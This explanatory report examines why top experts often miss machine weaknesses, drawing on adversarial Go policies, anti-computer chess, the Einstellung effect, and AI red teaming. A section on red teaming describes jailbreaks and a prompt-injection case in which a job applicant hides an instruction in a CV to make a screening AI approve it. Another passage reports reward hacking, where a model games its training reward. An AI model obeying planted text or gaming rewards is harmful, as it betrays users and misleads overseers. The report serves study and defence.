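# Why top domain experts often fail to find the weaknesses of machine systems

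## What a machine weakness is, and who looks for one

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any human professional. In 2022, a group of researchers trained a second program solely to defeat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) reports that the second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Yet the second program was bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and over more than 2,300 games on a public server it held a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Professionals and enthusiasts had practiced with KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the flaw that let it win. In other games, in software testing and in attacks on language models, the people who know a subject best have also missed weaknesses that an amateur or a search program later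 exposed. Anyone choosing people to test an AI system needs to know why this happens.

### Average case and worst case

A weakness is a kind of input or situation in which a system fails repeatedly, as opposed to a single error such as one bad move in a long game. If a game-playing program misjudges the same shape on the board every time it comes up, an opponent can aim for that shape.

A weakness is harder to define in language models, because they generate text partly at random and the same question can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this by sending a model one query many times and recording the share of replies that show the unwanted behavior. For many queries the share was below 1% but above zero, including attacks that seemed to fail when tried only once.

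Suppose a system answers 99.9% of ordinary questions correctly and fails only on one kind of question, which makes up one in a thousand of the questions people ask. Its average-case performance (on typical inputs) is 99.9%, but its worst-case performance (on inputs chosen to defeat it) is zero, because an attacker who knows which kind it fails on can ask only that kind. A second system with the same average would get the same score on an ordinary exam, but its errors occur at random, so an attacker can expect only one failure per thousand questions, however they choose them.

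The exam may also include no questions of the bad kind. If one question in 1,000 is bad, a tester who draws 100 at random has a 90% chance of missing the bad kind (0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times). With 1,000 questions the chance is still 37%, and it takes about 3,000 to bring it under 5%. If only one question in a million is bad, a sample of 3,000 has a 99.7% chance of containing none. Jones and colleagues note that typical test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times a day.

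So a good average is weak evidence about the worst case. Prompts known to cause trouble are also weak evidence about average behavior, as OpenAI has measured. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the misbehavior. They then compared their forecasts with what happened after release. In the categories where a comparison was possible, when the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Using prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, they were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The team estimated that its method can detect new misbehavior down to about 3 cases in 100,000, and it still wants stress tests for anything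 rarer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, measures a related gap. It uses questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Part of that drop would occur even if errors were random, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four out of four only 89% of the time. But the errors were not evenly spread. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

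### Why a rating does not reveal the flaw

The usual summary of strength in games is a rating, which gives each player a single number. Ratings cannot express non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper beats rock, so it would need a higher rating than rock, but scissors would need a higher rating than paper, and rock a higher rating than scissors.

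The Elo system, best known from chess, gives each player one number $r$ and predicts the chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ from the difference:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and more of them if the result was a surprise. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proved that when a single rating per player can't express the pattern of results, the ratings depend on who plays whom.

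To illustrate the theorem, suppose each of the three players wins 90% of its games against the one it beats. If all pairs meet equally often, all three get the same rating, and the system predicts an even contest every time. If rock and scissors never meet, scissors gets the highest rating, paper the middle and rock the lowest. The ratings then predict that scissors would beat rock about 99% of the time (multiplying the two 9-to-1 odds gives 81 to 1), when it would actually lose 90% of those games.

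KataGo's rating came from games against people and programs that were trying to play good Go. It did not include games against an opponent that could beat KataGo but played badly against everyone else. Adding those games would lower KataGo's rating, but a reader of the ratings still could not tell which opponent had beaten it, or how.

Wang and colleagues use the loop to test whether a program has found a specific flaw in KataGo or is simply a better Go player. A better player would also beat everyone else, so a program that beats KataGo but loses to novices must be exploiting a flaw.

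Some theorists had expected the frequency of such loops to follow the shape of a spinning top, which *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes as few loops among weak players, many among middling ones and the fewest among the strongest. Wang and colleagues treat their result as evidence against this model. That may be slightly unfair, because the model counts loops among players at one level of skill, whereas the KataGo loop runs from superhuman play down to a beginner.

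### Who does the looking

This report often refers to four groups, including domain experts and attack specialists. Domain experts have top skill or credentials in the subject the machine works on, such as Go or virology. Attack specialists are good at making a particular kind of machine fail, whether or not they are experts in its subject.

Open crowds consist of whoever turns up. Thousands of people signed up to test eight language models at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. In November 2026, Google opened a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The benchmark behind that contest also drew on the public, since Kelly and colleagues started from failures that users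 had posted on X and Reddit.

Search programs automatically try more inputs than any person could. The program that beat KataGo is an adversarial policy, a program trained only to beat one other program.

The groups overlap, which makes them hard to compare. People skilled in attacking machines chose KataGo as the target and designed the search, so the search program did not find the weakness alone, and one of those people was a Go expert. Experts also never looked for some of the weaknesses they are said to have missed. A professional who studies with KataGo every morning wants to get better at Go and has no particular reason to look for positions where it fails.

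### Red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Red teaming is trying to make a system fail so that its owner can learn from the failure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers and had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems.

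The term "red teaming" took on a looser meaning when it moved from computer security to AI. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) gives the official US definition for computer security, which is a group of people with permission to imitate a likely adversary's attack. NIST (2025), the standards agency behind that definition, defines AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, often by adversarial methods. A panel of doctors asking a chatbot about drug doses would meet the second definition. CSET thinks contests like the one at DEF CON resemble stress-testing more than hacking, and warns that a company can red-team a model without making it safe or secure. When a developer announces that experts have red-teamed its model, it therefore helps to know who the experts were and what they did.

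A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user.

In prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party and the user is the victim. A recruiter might ask an AI system to score job applications, and an applicant might hide an instruction in their CV telling the system to approve it. David C gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The attack works because a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's text as one stream of words, with no built-in boundary between them. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely. David C adds that many security professionals with experience of websites misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it works like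 SQL injection, an older attack on databases that has a proper fix.

People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as the programmer Willison (2024) has complained. NIST's glossary does not help much, since it also recognizes a "direct" prompt injection that the user carries out. Keeping "prompt injection" for planted text is clearer, and it shows that testers need different skills for the two attacks. Anyone can check whether the recruiter's system approved the bad CV, but only a chemist can tell whether a jailbroken model's chemistry would work.

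### Finding, using, judging and overseeing

A good deal of confusion about who is best at breaking machines comes from running four different jobs together.

Finding a weakness means discovering a kind of failure that nobody knew about, which can be far harder than exploiting one that someone has already described. In Go, the search program found the weakness, and a human expert then learned the trick from its games and beat strong programs unaided. People can now beat such programs, but this does not settle whether a person could have found the weakness.

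Judging a weakness means deciding how much it matters. The challenges at DEF CON ranged from getting a model to insist on a wrong answer in mathematics to getting it to reveal a (fake) credit card number, and counting successes gives both the same weight. Majumdar and colleagues want organizations to rank findings by risk and accept that they need not fix everything. They propose that technical teams probe the models and domain specialists assess what a failure would do in the world. This division assumes that each group is better at its assigned task, an assumption that needs evidence.

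Overseeing means judging a system's daily work and deciding whether to accept it. Nobody has picked the inputs to be hard, and nearly all the work is fine. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviors including one they call calculator hacking, a form of gaming the training reward. It appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. An overseer who caught every case and wrongly flagged 1% of the good conversations would still raise more than 28 false alarms for each real one. An attacker doesn't have this problem, because a thousand failed attempts do little harm if the next one works.

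### Five explanations

More than one of the following explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions on questions that can be tested, such as whether a top player would catch up after enough practice against the machine, and whether a crowd no bigger than the panel of experts would still find more weaknesses.

1. Beating a machine is a skill of its own, which strength in the subject does not supply; chess players had to learn anti-computer play, which means choosing moves because the program handles them badly, even if they are poor against a person.
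2. Expert habits hide the weakness, because long training teaches people to dismiss the odd-looking moves and questions on which the machine fails.
3. The flaw lies among so many possibilities that a person, however skilled, tries too few of them, and a search program tries enough.
4. Outsiders find more because there are more of them, so the successful amateur is the visible one out of thousands who tried.
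5. Domain experts do find weaknesses, and theirs are the ones that matter most, but a simple count of failures gives them no credit for it.

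## First view: beating a machine is a separate skill

David Levy, a chess International Master (one step below grandmaster), beat programs with a style he called doing nothing, but doing it very well. He made few threats, kept the pawns locked together and waited for the program to spoil its own position. *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989) quotes the British AI researcher Donald Michie, who thought this style scored heavily against computers but did not work against human masters. Michie also expected some stronger players to do worse than Levy against computers, because they would give in to the temptation to play tactically and get lost in the calculations.

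If Michie was right, the master, Levy and the program form a rock-paper-scissors loop, in which the master beats Levy, the program beats the master, and Levy beats the program. A rating earned against people would then be a poor guide to who can find a program's weaknesses, and a tester would have to study the program itself as an opponent. The way chess programs of that time chose their moves is a good reason to expect this.

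### How the programs chose moves

A chess program of the 1980s or 1990s searched ahead and then scored what it found. The search listed every legal move, every reply to each move, every answer to those replies, and so on down to a set depth. Programmers measure this depth in plies, one ply being a single move by one side. At the bottom of the tree, a formula gave each position a number. Most of the number came from counting pieces (a pawn is worth 1, a knight about 3, a rook 5), with small corrections for things like an exposed king. The program then worked backward, on the assumption that each side would pick its best move. If $e(s)$ is the formula's score for a position $s$, and $s_m$ is the position after a move $m$, then the value of $s$ after a search of $d$ plies is

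$$V_0(s) = e(s), \qquad V_d(s) = \begin{cases}\max_m V_{d-1}(s_m) & \text{if the program is to move}\\ \min_m V_{d-1}(s_m) & \text{if the opponent is to move}\end{cases}$$

Within its search depth, a program like this hardly ever miscalculates. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), a history of computer chess by a grandmaster and a computer scientist, gives the example of an eight-ply search, which rules out any blunder that shows up within four moves by each side. Short traps win many games between people, but they are useless against such a program. Keene prints a 1988 game in which Ildiko Madl, a member of Hungary's gold-medal women's Olympic team, lost badly to a chess computer on sale in shops. She threatened mate, which might have unnerved a person, but the computer replied with a sequence that won a pawn and exposed her king.

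Beyond its search depth, the program has only its evaluation formula to rely on, and most anti-computer play exploits this. A plan that takes 20 plies to work does not show up in a 10-ply search, so the program does nothing to stop it. Faster hardware is of limited help, because a typical position has about 35 legal moves and each extra ply multiplies the work. Plans take even longer in closed positions, where the two sides' pawns block each other, because the pieces have to maneuver behind the pawns for many moves before either side can capture anything.

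Programs also came with an opening book, a store of opening moves from published games. An odd early move took the program out of its book, so it had to calculate its own moves in a quiet phase of the game, where the formula was least reliable.

Players could also exploit the formula, which counted a rook at full value even when it could never move to a useful square again. In 1993 David Bronstein, a Soviet grandmaster who had played for the world championship in 1951, let the program Hitech take a pawn with a rook that then had no way out. The material looked level, but he won ten moves later. Bronstein liked to give up a pawn so that the formula would overrate the program's position, and then attack the king. He also made positions as complicated as he could, although the usual advice was to keep them dull, so even players who were good at beating programs disagreed about how to do it.

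### A quiet game against Deep Thought

Deep Thought, the predecessor of IBM's Deep Blue, searched more than 700,000 positions a second. In 1988 it became the first program to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Three years later it played an exhibition game in Sydney against the Australian master Darryl Johansen. Müller and Schaeffer include the game with comments.

On move 7 Johansen, playing White, pushed a pawn to d5. His pieces were not well placed to support it, but the move led to a closed center, and he knew that programs handled those badly. By move 14, his pawns on d5 and e4 and Black's on d6 and e5 blocked each other, so none of the four could move.

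Black's one active plan was to advance the f-pawn to f5 and open the position. The plan needed preparation and its benefits would come late, so Deep Thought's search did not rate it above moves that did nothing. On move 17 the program moved a knight from d7 to c5, then brought it back when a pawn attacked it. It then moved its other knight from f6 to g8 and back. After those four moves, every black piece was where it had been before move 17. Johansen had used his four moves to put a knight on f5 and advance two pawns on the other side of the board.

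A white bishop and rook then came in on that side, and on move 26 Black's queen retreated to the corner. On move 28 Johansen's knight took the pawn on d6. Material had been level until then, so the main term in the formula had shown no disadvantage for Black. Counting from Black's 17th move, the capture was 22 plies away, nearly three times the depth in Müller and Schaeffer's example. Deep Thought's operators resigned after move 37.

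### The AEGON tournaments

The longest series of games between people and programs was a tournament that the Dutch Computer Chess Federation held in The Hague every year from 1986 to 1997, sponsored by the insurance company Aegon. Equal numbers of people and programs entered, and every game paired a person with a program. The organizers used the Swiss system, in which players meet opponents with similar scores so far. The tournament usually had six rounds, but it had seven in 1986 and five in 1989.

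| Year | Entrants per side | People's points | Programs' points | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 11 | 41½ | 35½ | Fred van der Vliet, 6 of 7 |
| 1987 | 13 | 39½ | 38½ | Martin Voorn, 6 of 6 |
| 1988 | 16 | 53 | 43 | Lex Jongsma, 6 of 6 |
| 1989 | 16 | 57½ | 23 | Ad van den Berg and Fred van der Vliet, 5 of 5 |
| 1990 | 14 | 47 | 37 | Hitech (a program), 5 of 6 |
| 1991 | 20 | 74 | 46 | John van der Wiel, 6 of 6 |
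| 1992 | 24 | 84 | 60 | David Bronstein, 6 of 6 |
| 1993 | 32 | 93½ | 98½ | David Bronstein and John Nunn, 5½ of 6 |
| 1994 | 38 | 114 | 114 | Larry Christiansen, 5½ of 6 |
| 1995 | 48 | 132 | 155 | John van der Wiel, 5½ of 6 |
| 1996 | 50 | 137½ | 162½ | Yasser Seirawan, 6 of 6 |
| 1997 | 50 | 148½ | 151½ | Yona Kosashvili, 6 of 6 |

At first the people were all local players. Müller and Schaeffer write that some of them prided themselves on their anti-computer play. The first grandmaster, Hans Ree, entered in 1989 and scored 4½ out of 5. That put Ree behind two of the local players, Van den Berg and Van der Vliet, who won all their games against opposition of about the same strength, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Aegon 1989*. (The points for that year add up to half a point too many because a communication fault stopped one of Hitech's games. The organizers gave its opponent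 the win, and also let Hitech keep half a point from an extra game.)

Half a point is very little, but Van den Berg did well again in 1991. He scored 4½ out of 6, and Velimir Tudjman, another player from outside the top ranks, scored 5, while the grandmasters Gennadi Sosonko and Bronstein scored 4 each (Chessprogramming wiki, *Aegon 1991*). In 1993 Van den Berg came sixth of 64 (Chessprogramming wiki, *Aegon 1993*). Three good results in five years are harder to attribute to luck than one.

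From 1991 on, however, a grandmaster won or shared first place every year. Once strong players started taking the programs seriously, the local players no longer had the best results.

The programs improved as well. One of them, Rebel, had a performance rating (the rating that would match its results in that one event) of 2470 in 1994 and 2619 in 1997, according to its own website. Its author explains in *More stories* (2015) that Aegon had to invite more and more grandmasters to keep the human side from losing, until the event became too expensive. So the close score in 1997 does not mean that people had caught up. Müller and Schaeffer warn that the line-ups changed too much for the series to count as a scientific experiment.

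### Did the specialists beat their ratings?

If beating machines is a separate skill, people who have it should score better against programs than their ratings predict. The Elo formula allows a rough check, although the ratings come from different lists and the matches were short.

Levy is the best-known case, but a mixed one. In 1968 he bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7 with a score of 3½–1½ (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*). That score was slightly worse than the ratings predicted. Levy was rated 2320, and *The intelligent gamer* (Levy, 1984) puts the program's strength at about 1850, a gap that predicts 4.7 points out of 5. Even if the program was as strong as 2040, the rating of its previous version, Levy should have scored 4.2.

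Levy's 1984 match against Cray Blitz is better evidence. Cray Blitz was the reigning world computer champion and had reached a rating of 2258 in 1981. Based on the players' ratings, Levy could expect to score 2.4 points out of 4, but he scored 4. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *look back cray blitz* notes that he had lost some games to programs by then, but never a match.

By December 1989, when Levy lost 0–4 to Deep Thought, whatever advantage he had in 1984 was gone. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Levy was rusty and prone to blunders, and one of the program's operators later told him that the team had added 30 terms to its scoring formula before the match. Deep Thought had performed at about 2570 the year before. A player rated 2320 should expect to score 0.8 points out of 4 against an opponent of that strength.

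Van der Wiel and Bronstein did far better than expected from their ratings. Van der Wiel was rated 2570 when he won the 1995 AEGON tournament with 5½ points. He could have expected 3.8 if all his opponents had been as strong as Rebel, which performed at 2473 that year. Bronstein was rated only 2405 in 1993, when he also scored 5½. He could have expected 2.4 against opponents at Rebel's 1994 level.

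These two players' results are partly a selection effect, because someone in a large field will always have a very good week. But Van der Wiel had two such weeks, and Bronstein's scores over four years (4, 4, 6 and 5½ out of 6) suggest that he was learning. The programs were getting stronger, while Bronstein was in his late sixties and his rating was falling. Müller and Schaeffer also think he learned what to do against computers and what to avoid.

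In the Harvard Cup, an American series held from 1989 to 1995, grandmasters with similar ratings had different results against chess programs. Joel Benjamin was rated close to the other grandmasters, but in 1993 he won all six of his games, while the human side as a whole took 75% of the points. In 1994 he scored 6½ out of 8 (81%), compared with 61% for the human side. Alexander Shabalov, rated slightly higher than Benjamin, tried to take the program WChess out of its opening book that year and lost.

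Knowing the rules of anti-computer play was not enough. Hartston (1995) wrote in *Chess*, a newspaper column on that year's AEGON tournament, that every grandmaster knew them: leave the book, keep the position closed, and slowly build an attack that the program detects too late. Following them under tournament pressure was much harder. After four rounds the programs led by 106½ to 84½, and Van der Wiel was the only person among the nine leaders. Susan Polgar, soon to be women's world champion, tried another standard method that year, heading for an endgame and waiting for the program to go wrong, but the program won the endgame.

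Levy passed some of the skill on. Michie describes an informal game in which Dominic Lawson, a former county player of about 2250 strength, faced Deep Thought after about an hour's briefing from Levy. Lawson got the program into serious trouble, but then ran short of time and lost. The evidence is one fast game, reported secondhand, but Deep Thought had beaten a grandmaster about a month earlier.

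### Giving a Go program 29 stones

In Go, a weaker player facing a stronger one gets a handicap of extra stones, placed on the board before the game starts. Each stone makes up for roughly one rank, and people rarely use more than nine.

In August 1998, at the US Go Congress in Santa Fe, the computer scientist Martin Müller gave the program The Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and won by six points. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (Müller, 2001) describes the game. Müller began by scattering stones around the board to probe for weaknesses, and at first the program defended well. It then spent too many moves trying to rescue a corner group, and lost the group anyway. Later Müller killed a second group by exploiting a hidden link between two areas that each looked safe. Most of the program's moves were reasonable. Its main mistake was to fight a stronger opponent on equal terms when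 slow, safe moves would have preserved some of its enormous lead.

Many Faces was a strong program by the standards of the time, and it won the main computer tournament a few months later. But Müller calls himself a 6-dan amateur, which is a very strong rank, though computer-go.info, a website that collects games between people and programs, lists him as 5 dan. We can't tell from this game alone how much of the result came from knowing how programs go wrong and how much from being good at Go.

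A weaker player who had studied a Go program did better against it than much stronger players. In November 1997 three trainee professionals, of about 6-dan amateur strength, each gave 11 stones to a program called HandTalk, and two of them lost. Jean-loup Gailly was a 5-kyu amateur, about ten ranks below them. At the usual one stone per rank, he should have been able to give HandTalk about one stone. In 1998 he gave it at least 17 and won (computer-go.info has 17 in its table and 20 in its text). He had played many games against the program to learn its weaknesses. His commercial version may have been weaker than the one the trainees faced, but it would have to have been far weaker to explain a 16-stone difference. The site estimates that someone who keeps playing the same program can improve by nine stones or more.

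Still, strength at Go mattered a lot. Martin Müller notes in *Computer Go Game Records* that Janice Kim, a professional, beat HandTalk in 1997 after giving it 25 stones. So a professional and a very strong amateur gave the biggest handicaps on record.

Gailly's knowledge was also specific to one kind of program. From about 2008 the leading Go programs chose moves by playing out many partly random continuations, so an opponent could no longer count on the same blunder in the same position. Such programs tend to be good at slow plans and poor at spotting traps, the reverse of the chess programs that Levy faced. A player who had learned to beat one type by waiting would have needed a different approach for the other.

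### When anti-computer play stopped working

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played anti-computer chess in the 1997 match against Deep Blue. In the third game he opened by moving a pawn one square to d3, which almost no grandmaster does, hoping the program would play badly without its opening book. That game was a draw, and Kasparov lost the match 3½–2½. He wrote afterward that anti-computer chess had also been anti-Kasparov chess, because slow, passive positions did not suit him. Top players get much of their strength from opening knowledge and a practiced style, and the unusual openings kept Kasparov from using much of either.

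But the match is weak evidence about the method. Vladimir Kramnik, who later became world champion, writes in a foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book that Kasparov was still the stronger player and lost his nerve. When Kramnik reviewed the games with the program Fritz on a laptop, Fritz's moves were on the whole slightly better than Deep Blue's.

Kramnik's own match in Bahrain in October 2002 is more informative. He played eight games against Deep Fritz after practicing for months on a copy of the program. He drew the first game and won the next two with standard anti-computer play, building long-term advantages that lay beyond the program's search. Another draw put him ahead 3–1, but he lost the fifth game through a simple blunder.

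In the sixth game, still a point ahead, Kramnik sacrificed a piece for an attack. Searching programs defend best against sharp attacks, and Deep Fritz found the defense. Kramnik resigned, although later analysis suggests that he could still have drawn. The last two games were draws, and the match ended 4–4. Kramnik had won two games with anti-computer play and lost one after abandoning it, all against the same program in the same match. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as chess offers, but it rests on three decisive games.

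By then the advantage was already shrinking. Van der Wiel had reportedly never lost a game to a computer, but in 2001 he lost a six-game match to the program Rebel by 2½–3½, according to Rebel's website. In a 2005 match, titled players scored 1½ points and the programs scored 14½, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Kramnik lost a second match to Deep Fritz in 2006. He thinks that within two or three years no person could beat a top program.

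### Separate from mastery, or added to it?

The results fit a model in which a player's strength against a program is their ordinary strength plus a bonus for knowing how that program fails. On the assumptions above, the bonus is 300 to 500 rating points for Van der Wiel in 1995 and Bronstein in 1993. This estimate is probably too high, since both were tournament winners, but even half of it would explain why a player rated 2405 could finish ahead of much stronger grandmasters. The model also explains why grandmasters took over the top places at AEGON, since they could learn the method too and had greater ordinary strength.

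In chess, a player had to be fairly strong already to benefit from the bonus. Johansen's locked center only gave him time. He still had to know where his pieces belonged and how to break through, and a beginner in the same position would probably have lost to Deep Thought. As searches grew deeper and programmers improved the formulas, the bonus shrank while the programs' overall strength kept rising. Müller and Schaeffer put the best programs above 3000 from 2004 on, when the best human players were rated about 2800.

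In Gailly's case, by contrast, HandTalk's weaknesses were so large that a middling amateur who knew them could do more against it than trainee professionals who did not. KataGo's flaw was larger still, since even a program with a beginner's skill could exploit it. So how separate this skill is from mastery seems to depend on the size of the flaw. It takes a strong player to turn a program's small mistakes into a win, but when a flaw can lose the program the whole game, knowing where the flaw is matters much more than being good at the game.

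## Second view: expert habits hide the weakness

The trainee professionals who lost to HandTalk may simply not have known how the program went wrong. A stronger claim is that their training made its mistakes harder to discover. Go players learn over years of study to dismiss certain moves at a glance, and a machine may go wrong on those moves. If this is right, experts should do worse than novices at finding some faults, even with the same access to the machine.

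Psychologists have studied two habits that could hide a machine's weaknesses from experts. People tend to overlook a better solution when they see a familiar one, and they tend to expect a machine to struggle with whatever they find hard.

### A good move that hides a better one

In 1942 the psychologist A. S. Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water with jugs. One method solved the first five puzzles. It also solved the next two, but those had a shorter solution, which over 80% of the participants missed. The last puzzle had only the short solution. About 64% of the participants failed to solve it, compared with 5% of people who had never seen the first five. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

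Solving five puzzles doesn't make someone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet looked for the effect in strong chess players in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008). They used a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was a five-move smothered mate, a sequence every trained player knows, in which the attacker gives up the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's escape square. The other was less familiar and took three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that smothered mate no longer worked. A group of weaker players saw only this version.

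| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short mate with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | more than 5 | 100% | – |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

All the experts noticed smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter mate. Those who failed gave up after 8 or 9 seconds, about as long as the others took to succeed, so they were no lazier. They also had the necessary knowledge, because they all found the shorter mate once the familiar one was no longer possible.

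Experts did about as well with a smothered mate on the board as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. Under the Elo formula, a player rated that far below an opponent, about 600 points, would be expected to score about 3 points in 100 games. But because the weaker players never faced the smothered mate, the comparison measures how much the familiar idea hurts an expert's performance. It doesn't show that a novice would have done better in the same position.

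Experts did not expect the effect to be so large. The team showed both solutions to 12 other players, rated about 2230 on average, and asked how many people would find the short one. These players guessed that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find it.

*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić and colleagues, describes an eye-tracking experiment that suggests why the search fails. Candidate Masters said they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for smothered mate. The researchers think the first idea steers attention toward whatever fits it, so people believe they are searching with an open mind when they aren't. The distraction also lasted. Players who had already seen the position with both mates took 78 seconds to solve the version with one, while players who hadn't took 37.

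Another chess experiment is closer to what might happen with a machine. Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 specialists in one line of play and showed them three positions. In the first, a standard plan worked. In the second, one piece stood on a different square and the plan failed, as the specialists knew. The third position kept that piece on its new square but had other changes that made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the other seven players did. Most of the players had thought of the right plan and rejected it. In the same way, a Go professional might reject a move against KataGo because it loses to any competent opponent, without checking whether KataGo would play the right reply.

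### Why the strongest players escaped

The players with the most training suffered least, which counts against the view that a lifetime of habit blocks the search. Every grandmaster found the three-move mate, although this perfect score may overstate their ability, since a curve fitted to all the results gives an average grandmaster only a 64% chance. The ranking was the same in four more ordinary positions, where International Masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. The AEGON results also count against this view. Grandmasters took over the top places once they started taking the programs seriously, and Bronstein, who had half a century of habits, was among the best of them.

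This is good evidence against the simple view that more expertise always means more blindness, but it is weaker evidence about experts examining a new machine. Bilalić and colleagues think the best players avoided this blindness because they had met the rarer pattern often enough to recall it in a few seconds, or to search in the right place. Nobody has had time to learn such patterns for the faults of a program that came out last month, so a world champion may be no better at finding them than a Candidate Master was at finding the rarer pattern after seeing the smothered mate.

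The effect also depends on the familiar idea being good enough. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, included three positions in which the familiar-looking move was a blunder, and none of their 17 experts played it. A professional who loses every game to a Go program can see that ordinary good moves don't work, and so has a reason to try something else. A doctor who tests a chatbot with questions about drug doses and soon finds a wrong answer is at more risk of missing other kinds of fault, because finding a real fault of a familiar kind gives the doctor no reason to stop asking about doses.

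### Expecting a machine to find hard what people find hard

A tester can't try everything and has to guess where a machine is weak. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such guesses. Their starting point is that a model's performance in use depends on which questions people choose to give it:

$$\text{performance in use} = \sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

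Here $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of questions of type $x$ that people give to model $f$, and $t$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A more capable model can therefore do worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users notice this and ask it only arithmetic questions, so all its answers are right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable. Its users see it handle the harder subject, trust it with all three, and ask about each equally often, so a third of its answers are wrong. A tester who reasons like those users would skip single-variable calculus and miss the fault.

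To see how people generalize, the researchers asked participants in an online survey how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed the participants how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimates. This gave 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, a small language model could partly predict the changes. Its predictions suggest that people revise more after a wrong answer than after a right one, and that failure on an easy question lowers people's trust in a model on hard ones, while success on an easy question does little to raise it.

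These expectations would work well for judging a person, but they often failed for the models of the time. Llama-2, for example, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got basic arithmetic wrong. The researchers also scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched their answers. GPT-4, the most capable, came first when a wrong answer was no worse than a missed chance to use the model. It came last when wrong answers were very harmful, because people trusted it too widely, though its score was close to the best of the eight (0.379 against 0.392). The scores rest on predicted beliefs, not on what people said about each model. The participants were also ordinary survey-takers, so we can't tell from their errors whether a specialist's expectations would be better or worse.

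Quiz players are closer to being specialists. In *GRACE* (2025), a benchmark that compares people with six language models on quiz questions, the human players were best at literature, which was the weakest or second-weakest category for every model. The models did relatively well on science. They also did well on obscure topics when the clue contained a name closely tied to the answer, such as a neighborhood in Brooklyn. A literature expert who judged the models by a human standard would wrongly expect them to be strong in literature.

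*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people could often predict which images an AI system would misread. People seem to expect the system to struggle with the same images they do, and they lose trust in it when it misses something they find easy to see. This expectation should help them predict errors on blurred or cluttered pictures, which are hard for both people and machines, but not errors that no person would make.

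### A test made of surprising failures

Humanity's First Exam, the Google DeepMind benchmark, tests for errors that no person would be expected to make. Kelly and colleagues worked out which basic abilities were involved in failures that users had posted on social media, and then wrote 321 new questions. Each question had to test a single ability and produce at least one wrong answer when the team gave it four times to each of five recent models. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and shocking when a leading model got it wrong. The finished test has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. In one question, the model must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

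The team tested 18 models. The five best scored 100% on a loose measure that requires only one success in four tries, so they could solve these problems. On a strict measure that requires a correct answer every time, across repeats and variants, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. The least consistent of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower on the strict measure than on the loose one.

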